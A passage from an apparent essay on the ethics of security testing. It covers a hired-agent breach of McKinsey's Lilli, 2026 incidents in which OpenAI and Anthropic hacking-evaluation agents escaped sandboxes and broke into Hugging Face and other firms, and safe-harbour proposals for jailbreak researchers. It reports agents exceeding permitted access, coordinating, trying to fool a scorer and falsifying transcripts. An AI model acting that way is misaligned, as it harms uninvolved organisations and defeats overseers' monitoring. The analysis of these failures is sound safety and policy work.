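Someone who reads a consultant's messages invades her privacy and may use what he learns against her or a client. If he rewrites the system prompt, he can harm people who have never used Lilli. Suppose he made Lilli understate the debts of companies that clients were thinking of buying. A consultant would have little reason to doubt a figure from her own firm's assistant, and the client might pay far too much. McKinsey could restore the old prompt quickly, but it would still have to find every report that contained a wrong figure. He could also instruct Lilli to include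 confidential details in documents that consultants send to outsiders.

CodeWall adds that a rewritten prompt "leaves no log trail". Kiledjian thinks this is too absolute because some companies record every change to their databases, but he agrees that few have planned for this kind of attack.

Making even a small change to Lilli to prove the danger, such as having it end each answer with a harmless phrase, would be an experiment on McKinsey's staff. CodeWall says Lilli receives more than 500,000 prompts a month, or nearly 700 an hour on average. A change that lasted five minutes would therefore affect more than 50 answers, and probably many more during working hours. The tester also couldn't be sure that the phrase was the only difference, because models can respond to a new instruction in unexpected ways.

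There are safer ways to show the same thing. The tester can show that the login he obtained has permission to alter the prompts by reading a setting, without changing anything. If the company still has doubts, it can create a dummy prompt that no employee uses and let him change that, or its own engineers can try the attack on a separate copy of the system.

CodeWall deserves credit for apparently leaving the prompts alone, but it doesn't explain how it determined that it could alter them. The agent exploited a function that saved users' searches, so it could write something to the database, but that alone doesn't prove that it could rewrite Lilli's instructions. McKinsey has neither confirmed nor denied publicly that the agent could do so, but Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes the case as an agent that "breaches the prompt layer".

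### A break-in as an advertisement

CodeWall's post about the break-in also advertised for "design partners", organisations willing to let its agents test them continuously, and gave an email address that began "hackus". Price says he is the firm's only employee, according to *Company with 1 employee takes just 2 hours to hack McKinsey's AI* (Paul, 2026). For a business of that size, $20 was very little to pay for international publicity.

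Price can make a good case for what he did. McKinsey's own tools and its hired testers had missed the flaw for more than two years. A criminal could have run a similar agent just as cheaply and would not have told McKinsey about the flaw the next day, as CodeWall did. CodeWall waited until the company had fixed the flaw before publishing, and no published account suggests that it asked McKinsey for money. Hired penetration testers also earn their living by finding flaws. CodeWall behaved much better than MedSec, which bet against a pacemaker company's shares before telling the company anything.

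But a hired tester gets paid even if the results are dull, and the client decides what to make public. CodeWall's reward depended on attention, so it stood to gain from choosing a famous company, letting the agent continue after the first proof of the flaw and publishing the largest numbers available, and it did all three. Kiledjian says describing an ordinary website flaw as an AI hack is "effective marketing". He also thinks nine days from discovery to publication left McKinsey little time to check whether anyone else had used the flaw, although Price says McKinsey agreed to the date.

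CodeWall could have demonstrated its agent on a volunteer's system, and it was already advertising for volunteers. A less famous company would have attracted fewer readers, but CodeWall's marketing is hardly a reason to enter McKinsey's database. Using a volunteer's system instead would have left Lilli's flaw open for longer, but CodeWall didn't know about the flaw when it chose the target, so it can't claim that it broke in to deal with a known danger.

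Some companies would solve this by forbidding publicity. McGraw Hill withdraws its protection from testers who tell anyone else what they found, and Contextual AI requires approval before testers share details. Under such a ban, nobody would have looked into Paradox.ai's other passwords. A better rule would let testers publish but require them to declare what they are selling and to state separately how many records they could have opened and how many they opened.

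### What the applicants and staff knew

Nobody could have asked millions of applicants for permission. A consent box on the application form would mean little, because people who need a job will tick whatever the form requires. *The Menlo Report* would let the platform's owner consent for them in this situation. Carroll and Curry could have stopped when the password worked and asked Paradox.ai whether to go on, though they had trouble finding a contact there.

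McKinsey could easily have told its staff that outsiders might test Lilli. Its *Information Security Program Overview* (2025) says that the firm may monitor what employees send through its systems and that it hires an outside company for penetration tests. Service providers have to sign non-disclosure agreements. An employee who knew this might expect a tester to see some of her searches, but she would also expect the tester to be under contract. McKinsey could invite independent researchers to test a copy of Lilli filled with invented conversations, which would not expose any of her searches.

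In the same document, McKinsey promises to notify clients "without undue delay" when an incident affects their data. The section on incidents has no similar promise to employees. McKinsey may have told employees privately what the agent read, but its public statement reassured only clients.

McDonald's applicants and McKinsey's staff both benefited from the repairs. A fraudster who knew that someone had just applied to McDonald's could have posed as the recruiter and asked for bank details. Two researchers seeing five people's contact details was a small loss of privacy by comparison, and most applicants would probably have accepted it. The loss of privacy for McKinsey's staff is harder to judge because CodeWall hasn't said how many search histories its agent opened.

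Paradox.ai also promised a bug bounty and an easier way to report flaws. TechRepublic's *Fast Food, Weak Passwords* reported that the bounty had been launched, but Communications of the ACM found no sign of either measure. The company addressed its statement to clients and didn't mention contacting the five applicants, although it had their email addresses.

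## AI laboratories' tests that broke into outside systems

In July 2026, two AI laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, disclosed that their models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests that should have stayed on isolated computers. Unlike CodeWall's founder, the laboratories had not decided to send an agent after other companies. They were entitled to test their own models, but the companies that the models entered had not agreed to the tests and did not know about them.

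Laboratories measure how well a new model can hack to learn which safeguards it needs before release. The model attacks practice targets inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. Testers often switch off the safeguards that make the model refuse such work, because they can't measure its abilities well if it refuses. Everyone outside the laboratory then depends on the sandbox to contain the attacks.

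### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

OpenAI's test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each one, an agent tries to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. In its technical report, OpenAI names two models that took the test: GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and a more persistent research model that it never intended to release. It ran both without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests, the instructions that tell its commercial models to stay within bounds, or the separate model that reviews risky actions.

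OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on this test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had to remove the filters to measure the models' ability, but it could have run the monitors, since a monitor can watch an agent without making it worse at hacking.

Some of the agents got out of the sandbox and reached the internet. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents and meant them to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers.

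Many of these agents had an exercise with no solution. The 898 exercises included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the exercises that the agents discussed came from that group. In its first announcement, OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, but METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Most already had the right flag by the time of the attack, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. The scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

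Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took complete control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private collections of source code and gathered keys to the company's cloud accounts, internal messaging and private network.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the agents opened five Hugging Face customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test. OpenAI found that one agent had copied rows from a private dataset into a public one, where other people could have read them.

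The agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the attack. In an update to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services after finding the login details exposed online, and that they had used a few more accounts in other tests. The account holders may have been careless, but finding login details online does not give anyone permission to use them.

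### Who noticed first

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own monitoring and announced it on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then it had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, begun replacing keys and reported the attack to law enforcement. Its staff could tell from a log of more than 17,000 events that the attacker was an autonomous AI system, but they did not know which model it used or who was running it.

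To analyze that log, the staff first submitted the attacker's commands to commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that they could run themselves. OpenAI had removed similar safeguards from the attacking models for a test.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert about strange activity on OpenAI's own systems led its staff to the ExploitGym test. The next day they found Hugging Face keys among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two in response to the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI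 told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July.

The announcement gave OpenAI too much credit by stating that its security team had discovered the activity internally. OpenAI's alert concerned its own systems and came six days after the break-in at Hugging Face had ended. The company might well have traced the attack without Hugging Face's statement, because the stolen keys were in the files it was examining, but too late to prevent anything.

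### Three organisations and an open connection

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Versions of its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. All three incidents involved the test environment of Irregular, a contractor. Willison quotes Anthropic as explaining that six runs caused the incidents, four of which affected the same organisation. That rate, about one run in 23,500, would be excellent for many kinds of software fault, but a laboratory that runs hundreds of thousands of tests will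 still affect outside organisations.

Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. While searching for its flag, Claude came across real companies' systems, treated them as part of the exercise, and broke into them using basic techniques.

A human tester with the same instructions could have made the same mistake at first. But a professional would also have an agreed scope, and should stop and ask when they reach an address outside it. Claude had only a general assurance that its environment was simulated. If it had been given a list of permitted addresses, it could have checked its targets against the list, and Anthropic's engineers could have enforced it.

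Either company could also have easily detected the misunderstanding by trying to open a public web page from inside the test environment. If each assumed that the other had checked, they repeated the mistake that left Paradox.ai's default password in place.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions in *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. That is correct, but the number of disclosures also depends on which laboratories have looked for such incidents. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, and the company found it within a day or so of starting its review in July.

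### What OpenAI knew beforehand

OpenAI attributes the attack on Hugging Face to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", but its own technical report makes parts of the attack look more predictable.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, one team noticed forbidden internet access and the agents' message board |
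| 27 June | Searched OpenAI's research network for ways in | An alert led responders to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Crashed an internal service that they had taken over | Responders discovered the takeover, shut the service down and blocked the route they knew of |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again, in new tests | OpenAI had restarted its hacking tests on 7 July and detected nothing suspicious until 19 July |

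Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of them.

The attack was an accident in that nobody told the agents to enter Hugging Face and, as far as anyone has shown, nobody expected them to. OpenAI can also argue that it responded properly on 5 July, when its staff took away the agents' passwords, closed the known route and reported the flaw to the software's maker. The agents got out a few days later through a different flaw that no one knew about. Security teams usually resume work once they have repaired a flaw, and they could hardly operate if they first had to rule out every unknown one.

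But the agents were a larger problem than the flaw. For weeks they had responded to difficult exercises by looking for ways around the restrictions, and closing one route did not change that. OpenAI could not have known which outside system was at risk, but after 5 July it could reasonably have been expected to keep the tests suspended until it had monitors watching them.

It may be unfair to blame any one person at OpenAI if nobody there had all the facts. The responders on 27 June recognised that agents were using an internal service to pass messages, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling the incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or see its importance. This does little to excuse the company, which is responsible for getting warnings to the people who decide whether to restart a test.

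Almost everything the public knows about these warnings comes from OpenAI. It invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate, and their three researchers spent six days at its offices. But the terms excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company limited the period they could examine to 7–13 July. METR says the permitted period began on 26 June, though it concentrated on the later dates. Either way, the researchers did not examine what staff had seen in May.

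METR took no payment for the work, although it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report. METR says nothing important to its conclusions was missing, except where the report notes otherwise. It also admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its decisions about wording and redaction. Its findings about the agents are still the best available, but they can't establish whether anyone at OpenAI argued for stopping the tests and was overruled.

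Anthropic can more reasonably call its incidents accidents, because it believed there was no internet connection and has disclosed no earlier warnings. It failed to check for a connection, which is a lesser fault than restarting a test after agents had already broken out of it, though the difference might not matter to the three organisations.

Outsiders could not have known that either episode was a test. Schneier suggests that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. He also asks why OpenAI should escape criminal charges, and compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experimental program that spread out of control across the early internet.

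### Who answers for what an agent does

Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, explain why it is hard to set limits on a test that an agent carries out. The first difficulty is that an agent may act differently on each run, whereas an ordinary scanning program performs the same checks each time and a tester can find out beforehand what they are. The reasons an agent gives for its actions may also be made up afterwards.

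An agent's impact is also open-ended because it has a general goal and many tools. Nobody knew that the agents would reach Hugging Face, so OpenAI could not have warned the company in advance. By contrast, a program written to exploit one flaw threatens the users of one product, and its author can warn the vendor before releasing it.

It is also unclear who will use such agents. Breaking into a company used to take years of training, during which most people also learned something about the profession's ethics. Someone without that training or knowledge of those ethics can now rent a model to do it for a few dollars.

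None of these difficulties is new by itself. For example, a network scanner can crash delicate equipment in a power station, but few people can run one there, and those who can work under agreed rules. Happe and colleagues argue that firm limits in one respect can make up for weak limits in another, and that agents weaken all of these limits at once.

The OpenAI case suggests that the situation is worse than this. Its users were a few specialists at a leading laboratory, so the third difficulty hardly applied, but their expertise did not make up for the other two.

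Happe and colleagues start their analysis of blame from the law of principal and agent, under which someone who delegates a task remains responsible for the delegate's foreseeable actions. They also consider a stricter approach by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who by default assigns full responsibility to everyone who helped cause a harm, whatever they intended. Good reasons can override this default.

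To test these ideas, Happe and colleagues imagine someone who builds a hacking agent with the best safeguards available. A customer later replaces the agent's model with a more capable one, which gets past the safeguards in a way nobody could have predicted. The builder contributed to the harm, but they think it would be unfair to blame her for not foreseeing it.

This seems right, and it helps to sort out who was responsible for the OpenAI incident. The maker of the software that the agents exploited contributed to the break-in. So did the creators of ExploitGym, which included some unsolvable exercises, and the people who left their keys online. None of them had reason to expect hundreds of agents to combine these things into an attack. OpenAI built the models and set up and ran the test, so it can't pass the blame to a customer or supplier as the imaginary builder could.

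OpenAI had also unintentionally trained its research model in bad habits. In one training exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original instead, and the training system rewarded the copying. OpenAI later discovered that such behaviour had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the research model. The company did not know this in July, but it knew that models often cheat for rewards, because it had studied the problem for a decade.

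Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was arguably unauthorised, and some refused to join it. One hesitated, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Most people would blame a person who did this. Happe and colleagues ask whether an agent has the freedom and understanding that moral responsibility requires, and leave the question open. Hugging Face doesn't need the answer, because an agent can't usefully apologise or pay for a rebuilt server. The hesitations matter mainly as evidence that a laboratory can't rely on an agent's scruples.

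Happe and colleagues treat the Anthropic incidents, like OpenAI's, as escapes through newly discovered flaws. Anthropic's account does not support this, because it describes an open connection and basic techniques. The difference affects how much blame is fair, since an open connection is much easier to find beforehand than an unknown flaw.

They recommend that a human supervise any agent working outside a contained test environment. OpenAI could have followed this rule and still had the same result, because it thought its environment was contained. The rule would work better if it required supervision wherever an escape could do serious harm, however secure the sandbox is supposed to be.

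### When the test includes strangers

OpenAI recounts that one of its agents also proposed sending a dataset's owner a polite email asking for access. The agent flagged this as a possible ethical problem and asked the other agents to consent or veto. The reply was not to email the real owner without explicit consent.

A laboratory might deliberately let such an email go out, because agents may behave differently on an imitation internet and it is better to discover bad behaviour in a supervised run than after release. But the recipient would not have agreed to take part in the test. Some of the people an agent could most easily contact, such as maintainers of open-source software, also have little time to spare. Happe and colleagues describe how the cURL project, whose networking tool is found on billions of devices, stopped paying bug bounties in early 2026 after AI-generated reports, many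 of them worthless, overwhelmed its maintainers.

Researchers at the University of Minnesota had already shown how badly maintainers react to being tested without their knowledge. In 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu tested whether someone could slip security flaws into Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet. Using false names, they emailed maintainers a few small patches that appeared to fix minor bugs but would have introduced new flaws. They planned to reveal each flaw as soon as a maintainer approved the patch, to keep the flaw out of the software.

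The researchers did not at first ask their university's ethics board for approval, because they did not think they were studying people. The board later ruled that the experiment was not human research. As with the Encore censorship study, the board's definition missed what mattered, which was that the experiment used software patches to measure whether particular people could be fooled.

In April 2021, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux maintainer, banned contributions from the university after the same research group sent more questionable patches. The group said the new patches were unrelated to the experiment, but by then others had little reason to believe it. Volunteers reviewed more than 400 of the university's earlier contributions and found that most were sound. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

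The researchers explained in their apology that they had not asked permission because the maintainers would then have been watching for bad patches. Penetration testers solved this problem long ago by getting permission from someone in charge and not telling the staff when the test will come. The researchers could have asked the leaders of the Linux project, who might have let them test willing maintainers at some point over the following year.

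Wu and Lu planned to deceive people, but an agent might do so without anyone planning it. The agents at OpenAI tried to fool an automatic scorer, so a laboratory that lets persistent agents interact with strangers should foresee that they may try to fool a person. The laboratory could keep most of the realism by letting agents read the live internet but having staff approve every message before it is sent. In tests of how agents treat people, staff could play the maintainers.

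### What testers owe the people they harm

A laboratory's first duty is to tell the organisations whose systems its tests broke into. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Anthropic took slightly longer. It had found its incidents by 24 July and notified the three organisations on 27 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. Three days is tolerable if the company spent them confirming whom it had affected, although even a brief early warning would have let the organisations start investigating.

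The longer delay came before that, while Anthropic had the records but had not searched them. As a result, the organisation affected in April went at least 88 days without being told. A duty to give prompt notice does little good if it begins only when the tester happens to look. Laboratories should search the records of every hacking test for contact with outside systems within a day or two of the run, and software can do most of this work.

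Laboratories should not rely only on an agent's own record of what it did. METR found that the agents at OpenAI had researched ways to falsify their transcripts, and that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified passages, all on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its monitors use. A separate record of network traffic, kept where the agents can't reach it, would provide a check on both claims.

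OpenAI said it was notifying the owners of the services on which its agents had used other people's accounts. The account holders also need to know, because their keys were exposed and other intruders may have found them. A service can tell them, but the tester should make sure that it does.

OpenAI helped Hugging Face investigate, reported the software flaws its agents had exploited and removed material they had left on an outside service. It also gave Hugging Face access to models with fewer restrictions on security work, though Hugging Face could have used that access a week earlier. Hugging Face had already done most of the repairs itself, with its staff working around the clock and help from paid outside specialists.

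OpenAI's announcements describe this help but no compensation. Hugging Face has not publicly complained, and its chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. But OpenAI is also a Hugging Face customer, and Hugging Face may value good relations with it more than compensation. The case for compensation holds even without proof of negligence, because OpenAI ran the test for its own purposes and would have benefited from the results, while Hugging Face got only the costs. *The Menlo Report*'s principle of justice also supports compensation.

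Laboratories might stop looking for victims if they have to pay for each one they find. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs voluntarily, and it might have been less thorough if it had faced a large bill. Who pays should therefore be settled before anything goes wrong. Laboratories could take out insurance or pay into a common fund that covers investigation and repair for anyone their tests break into, so that reporting an incident would add little to their costs. They should have to pay much more if they conceal one.

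Victims of a break-in also deserve an explanation that does not come only from the company responsible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since called for independent investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether training caused the behaviour and whether the planned remedies would work. METR acknowledges that such an investigation could take weeks or months. A shorter inquiry could first establish the basic facts, which in OpenAI's case should include who saw the warnings in May and June.

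### What the laboratories changed

Anthropic suspended all its hacking tests on 23 July, as soon as it saw signs of internet access. It said it was "approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were ours alone". This is the right attitude towards a contractor's mistake, because the organisations that Claude entered had no dealings with either company and should not have to work out which one to contact. Anthropic also encouraged other laboratories to review their own records.

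OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, restricted access to the research model and stopped all work with it on 25 July. It paused part of the training of its newest models and was still delaying its largest planned training run when it published its report on 26 August. It is also putting risky tests behind two separate layers of network controls, so a single flaw should no longer be enough to let an agent out.

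Two of the changes are to the agents themselves: OpenAI is training its models to stop or ask for help when an exercise is broken or impossible, and to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them. This training addresses the cause more directly than a stronger sandbox does, but it will be harder to verify, because an agent that stops in a hundred practice exercises may not stop in the next one.

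OpenAI now requires monitors that read a model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools in training or testing. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after learning exactly what the agents had done.

An alert alone would not have been enough. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and people investigated but let the test continue. The most valuable change may therefore be the new procedure for the most serious kind of alert. Staff now have 30 minutes to show that such an alert is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. Previously, someone needed a reason to stop a test, and the people at Hugging Face, who had the best reason, were not present to object.

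## Jailbreaking chatbots and the proposed safe harbour

OpenAI and Anthropic can look for dangerous behaviour in their own models without anyone's permission, but an outsider who does this through an ordinary account usually breaks the terms of service, even if she harms no one and reports everything she finds. The developer can then close her account or threaten to sue. Since 2024, a group of researchers has been asking developers to promise not to do either to people who test in good faith.

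### What a tester agrees to when she signs up

A developer's usage policy lists what people may not do with its models. It usually prohibits getting them to produce content such as hate speech, misinformation or abusive images, and it may also prohibit jailbreaking itself. The terms of service make this policy part of the contract. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will write hate speech can therefore break the contract by asking it to, whatever she plans to do with the output.

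Losing an account with an AI company matters more to a researcher than losing one on many other websites. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) point out that search engines work without an account and many social media posts are public. The leading AI models require an account and show their answers only to the person who asked. A banned researcher can no longer study the model and may also lose access she needed for other work.

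The paper has 23 authors, including Alexander Robey, who led the tests on jailbroken robots. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public interest work. The paper omits most of the details to protect the people involved, so readers can't tell how many suspensions there were or how the companies would explain them.

The case they do describe involved Reid Southen, an artist and another co-author, who helped show that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. It gave no refunds, so the cost soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard to open a new account. Midjourney then changed its terms to threaten suspension or legal action over such research. It warned people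 who knowingly infringe copyright and cost it money that "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

Lawsuits seem to be a less immediate risk. The closest example in the paper is OpenAI's response to a copyright suit by the New York Times, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. A graduate student who can't afford lawyers may read about the case and decide to study something else.

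Longpre and colleagues heard in informal conversations with other testers that some had chosen milder subjects, such as text instead of images, or waited to see what happened to whoever went first. Others showed their findings only to close contacts. In a talk titled *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, a member of the group added that testers may worry about their chances of getting a job at the companies.

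These conversations are weak evidence of how common the problem is because, as the researchers acknowledge, they missed anyone who had given up on safety research. They also found that OpenAI often enforced its policy loosely, so the fear may have been greater than the risk. But a tester can't know beforehand whether a company will be lenient.

### Seven developers in early 2024

The team compared the policies of seven developers. Their table is now a historical record, but it explains what they wanted to change.

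| Developer | Protection from legal action | Explained how it enforced its rules | Gave reasons when it blocked someone | Allowed appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security research and some model safety research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only | Yes | No | No |
| Google | None found | No | In part | No |
| Meta | Security research only | No | No | No |
| Inflection | None found | No | In part | Yes |
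| Midjourney | None found | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | Allowed stress testing if the tester reported harmful results | No | No | No |

OpenAI came closest to protecting people who test a model's behaviour. It had extended its promise to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, but left unclear what this covered. Anthropic and Meta protected only conventional security research, such as looking for ways into other people's accounts, so someone who got a chatbot to insult her could have had less protection than someone who found a way to read strangers' conversations. Both companies also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

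Many researchers avoided the problem by studying Meta's Llama 2, which they could download and run on their own computers without an account to lose. This taught them a lot about Llama 2 but less about the commercial products most people used. Testers of those products couldn't easily tell whether the model had refused a request or a separate filter or the website had stopped it.

A year later little had changed. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside testing.

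### A promise not to sue

Longpre and colleagues asked developers to make two safe-harbour promises, one about lawsuits and one about accounts.

The legal promise would cover anyone who tests in good faith and follows the company's disclosure policy. The company would treat the research as authorised, waive the terms that forbid it, and bring no legal claim against the tester for bypassing technical protections. If someone else sued the tester, the company would make it known that the tester had acted in good faith.

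In return, the researcher would test only systems within scope and report flaws promptly. She would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and for longer if publishing them would break the law. She could not disrupt the service or deliberately look at other people's data. If she came across such data, she would have to stop, report it and delete her copies.

A company can make this promise only for itself. It can't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, and in some countries it is a crime to generate certain images, whatever the reason. The team therefore wanted governments to provide protection too.

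Developers would give up very little by making the promise. A criminal who wants a chatbot's help with fraud is unlikely to worry about a breach of contract, and he would lose any protection if he misused what he obtained. The threat of a lawsuit mostly worries researchers who publish under their own names.

### A promise not to lock the tester out

A researcher who is safe from lawsuits can still lose her account, often because an automatic filter flagged her requests. Under the second promise, which the team calls a technical safe harbour, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise good-faith testers and would reinstate any it suspended by mistake. It could not restrict research merely because the results might embarrass it.

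The team proposed two ways to do this. In one, universities and charities would approve testers, and the developer would give each institution digital keys for its testers. The developer could trace any misuse to the institution, which would be responsible for it. Meta has already used the University of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data.

In the other, a researcher would register her project before she began, listing her institution, the people involved, the forbidden subjects she planned to ask about and the dates. If a filter flagged her account, the company would check her requests against the registration. It could still suspend her if it had doubts, but it would have to tell her institution why, and she could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer. The team suggested about 30 days for the appeal.

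The proposed safe harbour would protect a professor much better than an artist. The company would check, among other things, whether an account belonged to a recognised research institution. Southen, an artist whose account suspensions helped to prompt the proposal, is the only author listed without an institutional affiliation. The promise of access therefore depends partly on who the tester is, unlike the legal promise, which depends on what she does. Charities could narrow the gap by vouching for people like Southen, if developers accepted the word of charities that criticise them.

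Promising access would also be riskier for developers than promising not to sue. The team argues that a safe harbour wouldn't help criminals, because someone would judge each tester's conduct afterwards. This is convincing for lawsuits, which also come afterwards, but an account suspension can stop a person before he gets what he wants. If a developer leaves an account open and its user obtains weapons instructions, he will still have them even if he is later found to have acted in bad faith. Registration reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, since someone with bad intentions can also work at a university.

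Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal needed a fuller response to counterarguments and more evidence about its effects. They also wrote about American law, so testers in other countries might need different promises.

### Who decides what counts as good faith

The proposal's most important condition was that the company should not be the only judge of whether a tester acted in good faith. Suppose a tester publishes a jailbreak after 90 days, and the company says that she published too much. If the decision were the company's alone, it could withdraw its protection when she most needed it. Under the proposal, she could defend her conduct in court, or before an independent reviewer if the dispute was about her account with the company.

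In January, HackerOne (2026) took up part of this idea by announcing a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that its customers can adopt. The company thought this was necessary because US prosecutors' policy of not charging good-faith researchers doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research, according to its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

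HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* covers attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The company and the researcher should try to agree on whether she acted in good faith, and look to accepted practice if they can't. The protection applies from the start of her work, even before she submits a report, and the company may not withdraw it retroactively. These terms are much better than "sole discretion", but HackerOne doesn't name anyone to settle disputes, and there is still little accepted practice for jailbreaks.

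The AI safe harbour is also opt-in, whereas HackerOne switches on its older safe harbour for every new programme. Adopting the AI version doesn't widen a programme's scope, so a company could display the badge while its chatbot remained off limits.

Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* reports that adopters grant limited exemptions from their terms of service, and only for systems they own or control. The shop whose chatbot Ruth wanted to test could adopt the safe harbour but could not waive the rules of the company that built the model. Neither HackerOne nor Help Net Security mentions a commitment to keep flagged accounts open, so a tester could be protected from a lawsuit and still lose her access.

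### When one jailbreak works on many models

A flaw in Shark's vacuums affected one vendor, but a jailbreak that works on one model may work on several others, because developers often train their models in similar ways. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, the 2025 successor to the safe-harbour proposal, deals with how outsiders report such flaws. It uses "flaw" broadly to mean conditions that allow a system to violate a policy, written or unwritten, on safety, security or other unwanted effects. HackerOne lists the paper among the recommendations behind its own safe harbour.

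Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned the idea into a reporting system in *FLARE-AI*. They began by comparing 12 existing ways to report AI flaws and incidents, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Even experienced researchers often didn't know where to send a report. One form had seven fields and another had 53. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. The team found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors whose models might have the same flaw, so a tester who wanted to alert every developer had to fill in a separate form for each.

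With FLARE-AI, she fills in one form. She first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Her answers determine which questions follow, and only six fields are compulsory. She can download the finished report and send it herself, or have the system send it to recipients she chooses from dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. FLARE-AI does not keep a copy.

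The question about child abuse material protects the tester as well as the children. Possessing such an image can be a crime even if a model generated it, so a researcher who attaches one to her report as proof might commit an offence by sending it. FLARE-AI stops the report and directs the researcher to the relevant authorities. Of the 12 older systems, only the AI Incident Database gave guidance on this.

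Sending a working jailbreak to many organisations increases the chance that someone will leak it, as happened with Laflamme's private report to Unitree. A tester could reduce the risk by sending the working version to the developer whose model she tested and telling the others only what kind of jailbreak it is until they ask for more.

The researchers tested early versions of FLARE-AI with people who had found real flaws, and fixed problems such as unclear terms. They have not yet measured whether it increases the number of reports or speeds up repairs. FLARE-AI gives testers no legal protection, and a developer can still suspend someone who sends a well-organised report.

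### What companies accept now

Most companies that sell AI products are much smaller than OpenAI, and many have given jailbreaks little thought. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 vendors whose products depend substantially on AI. They took the vendors from lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, and left out companies that merely put a chatbot on their website. They searched each vendor's site and the main bug bounty platforms for a disclosure policy.

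Ninety-six vendors, or 36 per cent, offered no way to report a flaw. Only 48 had policies that mentioned flaws specific to AI. The researchers read those 48 policies closely and recorded which problems each vendor would accept reports about.

| Kind of problem | Share of policies that accept it |
|---|---|
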